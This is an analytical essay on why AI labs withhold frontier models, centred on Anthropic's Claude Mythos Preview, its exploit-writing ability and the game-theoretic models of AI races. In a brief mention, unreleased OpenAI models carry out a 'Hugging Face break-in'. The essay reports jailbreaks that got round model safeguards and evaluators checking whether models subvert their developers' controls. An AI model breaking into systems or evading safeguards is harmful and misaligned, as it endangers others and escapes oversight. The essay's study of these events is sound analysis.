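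Historians still disagree about why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately steered the project away from a bomb. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg never understood how to make one and later invented his moral objections. Mark Walker puts more weight on the army's decision in early 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. That June, Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who recalled that they asked for so little money that he suggested more. The American project eventually cost about $2 billion, and the United States, unlike Germany, was not under air attack.

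Walker's account fits the records best. Germany could not have built a bomb by 1945 with the effort it made, and it made so little effort mainly because its leaders thought the task was too big. Nobody can now establish whether the physicists also felt relieved, or asked for less than they could have used. Heisenberg never had a workable design to withhold, so we can't tell from his conduct what he would have done with one.

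### The outcomes

| Case | Class | Best evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Restraint | The model existed, and staff later explained their motives | What an immediate release would have done |
| Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2022 | Mixed | Brin's admission, and Google's release of Bard within four months of ChatGPT | Whether Google could have served something as good as ChatGPT |
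| First Claude, 2022 | Restraint, probably | Anthropic's research papers from before ChatGPT | How good it was |
| Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters, 2023 | Restraint | Published test scores, and the coding model that Meta built from it | Why the delay became permanent |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Restraint, probably | The safety study, and a release after 25 days | Whether Kimi K2 played a part |
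| Behemoth, 2025 | Inability | Press reports of weak results, and Meta's spending afterwards | How far short it fell |
| German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945 | Mixed, mainly inability | The Farm Hall recordings and the decisions of 1942 | What the physicists would have done with a workable design |

Most of the rows show restraint, but the table probably overrepresents it, because outsiders learn about restraint more easily than about failure. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, and Anthropic chose to disclose that it had held back the first Claude. Outsiders know about Behemoth mainly because Meta advertised it before it was finished. If Meta had said nothing that April, the public might never have learned of a failed training run.

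Suppose labs fail to release 100 systems, 80 through inability and 20 through restraint. If outsiders eventually learn the reason in half of the cases of restraint but only 5% of the cases of inability, they will know of 10 cases of restraint and 4 of inability. Restraint will then seem to explain 71% of the absent releases, when it explains 20%. The official in the puzzle therefore can't use the table to estimate how likely it is that the silent rival had something to release.

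## What did the withholding of Claude Mythos Preview show?

Outsiders learned most of what they know about Claude Mythos Preview within about three months, whereas they waited years to learn as much about GPT-2 and the first Claude. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to put it on general sale. By the start of July, a British government institute had tested it, OpenAI had released a model with similar skills, and Anthropic had released a successor, withdrawn it because of a government order and made it available again.

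### What Anthropic said and offered as proof

The announcement was not a complete surprise, because *Fortune* had reported the model's existence in March after a data leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic's staff were probably already using the model by then.

In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to sell the model to everyone. It hoped eventually to sell models of the same class, but said it first needed safeguards to detect and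 block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a weaker model.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical reasons for withholding the model. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a way of using that flaw to do something the program's owner would not allow. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts when Anthropic tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and woke up to a complete exploit.

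Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They worried that, until then, attackers with a powerful model might move faster than the people who repair software, and they wanted to give the people repairing it a head start. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later called the model's ability to develop exploits "one of our primary motivations" for avoiding a general release.

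Anthropic had trouble proving a dangerous skill, as any lab would. More than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no fix, so it published cryptographic hashes instead of descriptions. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match and so confirm that Anthropic had it in April. Carlini and colleagues admit that until then a hash proves nothing about the document's contents. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

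In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared Anthropic's evidence to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports of flaws, but not how often the unfiltered model reported flaws that did not exist. That rate matters because a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. Even so, Schneier thought that holding the model back was a sign of seriousness.

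### How strong was the model?

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives test results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier systems. The hardest test the model completed was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

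Within about a month, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished the same attack in 2 of 10 tries. It also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert-level exercises that require breaking into a small target and retrieving a hidden "flag". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, anyone could already use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT.

AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and many people concluded that the model was nothing special. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports much better results for a later checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this stronger version as the one Glasswing's partners had from 7 April.

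| Measure | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, later version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack, completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in AISI's later report) |
| Attack on an industrial control system, completed | None | 3 of 10 | None |
| Expert-level flag exercises | 68.6% (73% in AISI's first report) | Not given | 71.4% |
| Months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws | Close to GPT-5.5 | About 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | About 3 (1 to 5) |

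Ten tries per model are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. Two identical models that each succeeded a quarter of the time would still differ by at least one success in about four comparisons out of five, so 3 against 2 doesn't show that either model is better. Even 6 against 3 is weak evidence. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, a particular one would have six or more about 18% of the time by chance.

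The last row of the table rests on more evidence, since Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests. It also explains why the two models had looked alike. Both already scored near the maximum on several of the older tests, so the difference appeared only on harder ones. Cheng and colleagues describe one of these, ExploitBench, which gives models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did so with any of the flaws in the standard set-up, though one did with two when it used its own special software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the academics who built the benchmark checked the results.

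Epoch AI was less sure about the other half of Anthropic's claim, that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had up to $100 million of free credits to search for flaws, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

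Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because people and AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

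Anthropic gave exploits as its reason for the restriction. Its claim about them was its strongest, and it held up in outside tests, so Anthropic had not invented the danger.

### Chips, cost and publicity

The best-supported doubt was about computing capacity. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) described a growing suspicion that Anthropic was limiting Mythos because it could not handle the extra demand. Anthropic said its only motive was safety, but it was certainly short of machines that spring and had been reducing customers' usage limits at peak hours. In May it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Anthropic then doubled some limits on its coding tool and dropped the peak-hour reductions for several plans.

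Officials in Washington had a similar worry. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to the 50 or so organisations that already had access, but the White House objected over both security and capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. A spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

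That reply is believable as far as the partners go, because a company that could barely serve 50 organisations would not ask to serve 120. From late April, the number of partners also stayed small partly because the government wanted it to, so an outsider who attributed it entirely to Anthropic's caution would have been wrong.

Serving the public could take much more computing than serving Anthropic's partners. If a heavy user of a $200 plan gets roughly $2,500 of computing a month, as Parekh estimated, forty thousand such users would use up the entire $100 million of Glasswing credits in a month. Anthropic could therefore be telling the truth about its partners and still be unable to offer the model to everyone.

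But a shortage of chips explains only part of what Anthropic did. A company with too few chips can sell to anyone at a high price and cap each customer's usage. Anthropic instead chose its customers by how much depended on the software they maintained, which a shortage doesn't explain.

The cost explanation has the same weakness. The Information ran an article titled *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. Mythos Preview cost partners five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic was selling to the public by early June. High prices would have kept most customers away, and including the model in flat-rate subscriptions might have lost Anthropic a lot of money. But a lab with an expensive model can charge a high price for it and let customers decide whether to pay.

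Another possible motive is publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summed up Anthropic's method as "Scare, hype, release". He noted that the company's valuation had jumped after the April announcement, and that some of its leaders had worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. The strongest evidence for his view is how quickly a model considered too dangerous to sell became available to anyone. Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the model went on sale.

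Others with no stake in the company were less suspicious. The independent developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and thought that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathised with the cynics but said that the model Anthropic eventually released made its competitors "feel small and dumb". A lab with a dangerous model gets attention by describing it accurately, so Anthropic's choice of what to show could serve both publicity and safety.

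### What the release, the order and the return changed

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched a new model to everybody as Claude Fable 5 and to the partners, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking or most kinds of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, they pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the filters. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, though AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

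Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to launching publicly. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. If so, Anthropic should have spent the interval building them, and there are signs that it did. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. Anthropic also accepted drawbacks that a publicity campaign would not have required. The filters blocked many harmless requests, and business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

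Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) fits this account badly. Published on 2 June, it says that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed the robust safeguards that a general release would need. Fable 5 came out a week later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had by then been attacking its safeguards for weeks, so most of the work on them must have been done by 2 June. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2 June claim was out of date or the company's standard had become easier to meet as the launch approached.

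The launch also gave the sceptics their best evidence about capacity. Business customers who paid by usage got Fable 5 at once. Subscribers got it as part of their plans only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough machines. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, though Anthropic described it as comparable or somewhat stronger. In June Anthropic charged for the model and rationed it but refused nobody, as a lab with too few chips would be expected to do. That makes its choice of customers in April look even less like a response to a shortage.

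Anthropic got its new chips and its new safeguards within the same few weeks, so the launch date cannot show which it had been waiting for.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic said in its defence that weaker, publicly available models could find the same flaws.

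An outsider looking for a Mythos-class model on 20 June would have found none, just as in April, but for a different reason. Anthropic had released one and wanted it back on sale, so its absence reflected the government's view of the danger and was no evidence that Anthropic lacked the ability to build one. The government's order also makes the marketing explanation slightly less plausible. Talk of danger had helped bring Anthropic attention, but now officials were treating its product as dangerous, which hurt the company. Anthropic may not have foreseen this in April, however, so it is little evidence of what its managers intended then.

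The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July and would then need credits, so Anthropic was still rationing it nearly two months after renting the extra chips. This rationing makes it more likely that the company could not have served everyone in April, when it had fewer machines and Mythos Preview was more expensive. Fable 5's return is not evidence of whether Anthropic would have opened Mythos Preview to everyone in April if it could have.

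By then the government was holding back OpenAI as well. It had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### What OpenAI's silence meant in early April

On 7 April OpenAI had released nothing that could match Mythos Preview. Its best public model in AISI's tests, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4% on the expert-level exercises and had never finished the 32-step attack. An observer might have concluded that OpenAI was far behind. Anthropic apparently thought so too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that Anthropic expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar skills. The observer could also have guessed that OpenAI had such a model and was withholding it because of the danger. This would have seemed more plausible a week later, when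 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to the general public.

Both guesses would have been wrong about GPT-5.5. OpenAI had it on general sale within about a month, so it must have been close to finished in early April, and OpenAI's staff may already have been using it. The silence on 7 April meant only that OpenAI was not ready that day. By the test for ability described earlier, OpenAI could not have released such a model within a day but could have within a month, and an observer who didn't know its schedule had no way to tell.

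How far off Anthropic's forecast was depends on which tests one trusts. AISI's first comparison suggests that a rival caught up in weeks. On Epoch AI's measure, GPT-5.5 was still about four months of ordinary progress behind the partners' version, which makes a forecast of six months look much more reasonable. An observer who thought OpenAI was behind would have been right, but probably wrong about how far behind it was.

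In Anthropic's own report, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Every leading lab was trying to improve the same things, so a reader who took this explanation seriously in April would have expected other labs' models to gain similar skills soon, whether or not the labs were aiming for them. AISI drew the same conclusion after testing GPT-5.5.

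OpenAI's release was also weaker evidence of disagreement with Anthropic than it seems. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders. Anthropic did much the same two months later with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The labs differed over whether the available safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic had some grounds for hesitating. AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final result because the version it received had a fault.

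A lab that looked only at which models had been released would have concluded that Anthropic thought such models too dangerous and OpenAI thought them safe. It would have learned more by asking how each company had tested its filters. Some sceptics, as Epoch AI reports, pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence that releasing Mythos Preview would have been safe, because Mythos Preview was considerably better at writing exploits and had no comparable filters in April.

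### What nobody outside Anthropic knows

The outside tests leave no serious doubt that Anthropic could build the model. It could also have sold some access to any customer willing to pay $125 per million tokens, as it was ready to do with its partners. It chose not to, so withholding the model was restraint, whatever the reason.

It is less clear how long the safeguards delayed a wide release. If Anthropic had enough machines in April, the safeguards account for all nine weeks between the announcement and the launch of Fable 5. If it needed Colossus 1 first, they account only for the few weeks between the new capacity coming into use and 9 June. A wide release may also have required a cheaper model, and Anthropic has not said when Fable 5 was ready. Its unpublished capacity plans from March would probably settle this.

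Those plans would not show how its managers weighed the danger against the shortage and the publicity. They had a model that could break into much of the world's software, at a time when they could not serve their existing customers properly. All three considerations favoured withholding it, so the managers may never have had to work out which would have been enough alone.

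## Would labs hold back more if they could see each other's systems?

If Anthropic's managers could have looked inside OpenAI in early April 2026, they would probably have found GPT-5.5 nearly ready for release. They might then have held Mythos Preview back longer, knowing that a competitor was about to face the same danger, or they might have rushed to release it before GPT-5.5 took their customers. Researchers have built several models of races in which each side's progress is partly hidden, but they disagree about whether openness makes a race safer.

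Most of these models concern how fast or how carefully labs develop systems, not whether they release them. A lab can keep a finished system in house while it builds the next one at full speed.

### Close rivals cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

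When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's equilibrium safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. Suppose enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader sets its safety at 0.2, the second team can't get ahead even by dropping all its precautions. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking a large enough risk. With its rival this close, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster.

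The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that don't know their own strength are always the safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A lab with a trained model now knows much more, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison.

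With full enmity, openness makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own strength takes big risks only when it is weak, so a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner will be reckless whenever the two teams are close, which happens more often. In the last row, openness makes the race safer, because a second team that wouldn't much mind losing has little reason to take big risks, and a leader who can see even a small gap can take some precautions.

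The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. A lead of one thousandth guarantees a win just as a large lead does, so two close rivals have a strong reason to compete over tiny differences.

### When winning is partly luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that rule, so a better score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness". Their players are states racing to implement a dangerous military technology, and they compare the same three states of knowledge. In a plain summary of the work, they illustrate how a team can be ahead on the key idea and still lose. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, but Soviet scientists had already made the same discovery and failed to apply it.

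A simplified version of the model shows why this matters, using illustrative figures that do not come from the article. Two evenly matched rivals have full enmity and know each other's capability. A team with a lead of x in score wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mx)), where m is the decisiveness. Cutting precautions slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its win more dangerous. Balancing these effects, both teams choose a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. The risk of disaster is 50% when m is 4 and 90% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the teams give up precautions altogether, as evenly matched teams do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

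Learning about a rival can also make a race safer. With m still at 4, suppose the two teams learn that one is 0.94 ahead. The leader then takes full precautions and the laggard cuts its own to a third. The laggard still wins a quarter of the time, so the risk is about 17%, compared with 50% for two teams that learn they are level.

Disclosure therefore helps or harms depending on how often it reveals a wide gap and how strongly close rivals react. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race with low decisiveness is perfectly safe whatever the players know. At moderate decisiveness, the race is most dangerous when each player knows only its own capability, so revealing capabilities helps. Openness becomes the most dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive. They also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a laggard's unsafe system can do harm. This raises the risk in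 all three cases, because each player relies partly on the other's precautions. They warn against trusting any single model too much, including their own.

It is hard to say whether a small lead would decide the race between AI labs. The lead among released models changed hands more than once in 2026, which suggests that a small lead wouldn't be decisive and that openness would help. But if a lab that automates its own research can pull away from the others, a few weeks' lead could be enough, and the warning from Armstrong and colleagues would apply.

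### A slowdown with a lag

In both of those models, players choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable system is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at rate λ.

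In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns profit e^(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's, and discounts future profit at rate r. Both firms can grow without danger if each develops at speed g, in step with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

In the version with hidden progress, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed deployment lag, L. A new system earns money and poses a danger only once it is deployed. If one firm secretly starts racing, its rival stays at the slow speed until it notices, a time L later. By then the first firm leads by (1 − g)L. The rival can start racing too, which stops the lead from growing but doesn't close it. The prospect of that response keeps both firms slow, and a longer lag makes the response come later and hurt the first firm less.

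If the hazard is constant above the safety level, the value of cheating, measured in multiples of the firm's profit at the start, is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫ from L to ∞ of e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

The first part is what the cheat earns before the rival's response takes effect, and the second is what it earns afterwards, when both race but it keeps its lead. The value of pacing forever is P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)). Proposition 4 of the paper compares the two:

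| Hazard | Can both firms keep pacing? |
|---|---|
| λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ < (1 − g)α | Only if L ≤ L*, where B(L*) = P(0) |
| λ ≥ (1 − g)α | Yes, however long the lag |

When the danger is low, both firms would rather race together than slow down together, so no slowdown lasts. When it is high, racing isn't worthwhile even against a rival that never reacts, so it doesn't matter how late the rival finds out. In between, a firm would cheat if it could go undetected for long enough. The general version allows the hazard to rise as systems pull further ahead of safety research, and uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In the middle case, the hazard must always stay below (1 − g)α.

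Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and r = 0.5. One more unit of capability then raises a firm's own profit by 49% and lowers its rival's by 18%. Pacing is worth 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5, and the two cutoffs for the hazard are 0.1 and 0.2. The formula for cheating becomes

B(L) = (1 − e^(−(0.2 + λ)L)) / (0.2 + λ) + e^(−(0.2 + λ)L) / (0.3 + λ)

At λ = 0.15 (about a 14% chance of disaster in each unit of time), cheating is worth 2.22 if the rival notices at once, 2.41 if it notices after one unit of time and 2.63 if it notices after three. The value of cheating reaches 2.5 at a lag of about 1.64, so pacing survives lags up to that length. At λ = 0.12, pacing survives lags only up to 0.54. At λ = 0.2, the value of cheating approaches 2.5 as the lag grows but never reaches it, so pacing survives any lag.

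These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured α, β or λ for real labs. If one unit of time were a year, the limits would be about 20 months at λ = 0.15 and six and a half months at λ = 0.12. GPT-4's lag of about seven months would be within the first limit and slightly over the second.

The proposition gives the conditions under which pacing can last, but it doesn't imply that firms will pace. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, even when both would prefer to pace.

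The assumption that a hidden system endangers nobody is doubtful, because unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. If hidden systems are already dangerous, a lab that cheats takes on some of the risk sooner, which should discourage cheating. But hidden systems can also speed up their owner's research, which makes cheating more rewarding, so the net effect is unclear.

In the model, a lab that withholds a finished system because it fears the harm also delays rivals from seeing what it has. Unless the lab reveals its progress in some other way, this delay makes a mutual slowdown in development harder to sustain.

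### What a misread silence does to a race

Suppose a lab holds back a strong system and its competitor takes the silence for weakness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with full enmity, a competitor that thinks it is 0.8 ahead runs a risk of only 20%. If it learned that its lead was really 0.1, it would run a risk of 90%. Correcting the competitor's mistake would therefore make the race more dangerous.

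The competitor might press its lead instead. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that is ahead has to wait while the other catches up. The leader is less willing to wait when the other firm is further behind, because the wait is longer and the leader gives up more. A lab that wrongly believes it is far ahead may therefore reject a slowdown it would have accepted if it had known the truth.

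Suppose the silent lab has nothing, but its competitor suspects it is hiding a strong system. A competitor with a real lead of 0.8 that believes its lead is 0.1 will unnecessarily run a 90% risk. Fear of the German bomb project had a similar effect on Rotblat and his colleagues. In the lag model, suspicion is enough to end a slowdown when danger is in the middle range, because a firm that expects its rival to race then does best to race too.

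A lab that wants its rivals to slow down with it also has to make sure they know that it has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can each permanently stop development. When one stops, the other learns of it after a random delay, so a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. If news travels slowly enough, stopping first only lets the rival pull ahead, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster happens.

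### The calls to pace the frontier

Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

By June, Anthropic was suggesting a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms treaties. The main labs would have to join, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed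 a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

Then in September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

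Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, as some banks do for their regulators. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the easiest of these agreements would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, and that a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be much harder.

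Amodei's plan resembles pacing in the lag model, with capability advancing no faster than safety research, but he doesn't treat the speed of that research, g, as fixed, as the model does. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas today's models can teach them a great deal. In the worked example, a hazard of 0.15 rules out pacing at any lag if g is 0.2, because the lower cutoff is then 0.16. If g is 0.5, pacing is sustainable at lags up to 1.64. So if safety research can now move faster than it could in 2023, that alone makes a slowdown easier to sustain.

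### What an evaluator inside the lab would reveal

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. If rivals learn of a new system while it is still internal, the lag L shrinks and a firm that cheats gains less. In the example with λ = 0.12, cutting the lag from one unit to half a unit would make pacing possible.

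The companies have begun to give independent evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed in November but argued that they fall short of that promise, because each evaluator gets only the access its own project needs.

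These arrangements would shorten the lag only if rivals heard the results quickly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. If it then took two months to write and clear a report, a rival could wait six months to learn what the team saw at the start. The team is also looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, so a rival would learn little from its findings about how far ahead those models are.

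In the lag model, news about capabilities would be enough, because both firms already know how dangerous racing is and respond only to each other's progress. Real labs disagree about the danger. A lab that puts λ at 0.08 in the worked example will race whatever its rivals do. If it learned that a rival had tested a similar system and held it back out of fear, it might raise its estimate to 0.15 and could then join a slowdown. For that, it would need to know the rival's reasons as well as its capabilities.

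Evaluators are less able to report reasons. Managers' motives come out mostly in conversations, and under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

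Anthropic's restrictions affect the official's puzzle more directly, because the company says information about compute and training is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. An outsider needs that information to tell whether a lab held back a system or was short of chips. The evaluators may learn it, but the public and the company's rivals may not.

An evaluator can still expose a false reason for delay. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Suppose a lab says it is waiting for better misuse filters. An evaluator can attack the current ones. If they hold up, the lab's explanation is doubtful. If they fail, the explanation fits the facts, but the lab might have delayed anyway because it had too few machines.

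### The case against openness

Armstrong and colleagues' result is a serious argument against disclosure, and it applies best to rivals that are nearly level and care a great deal about who wins. The leading labs may fit that description. If an evaluator revealed that two of them were a few weeks apart, both might cut their testing.

*Racing to Ruin* raises a less obvious objection. When firms quickly learn what their rivals do, each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm also fears its rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both firms may stop at once or both may race to the end. Faster detection can at first remove the better outcome, because a firm loses little by waiting to see what its rival does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only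 when detection is faster still. Partial openness could therefore be worse than either secrecy or near-instant disclosure, and the current agreements, with their pilots, redactions and delays, provide only partial openness.

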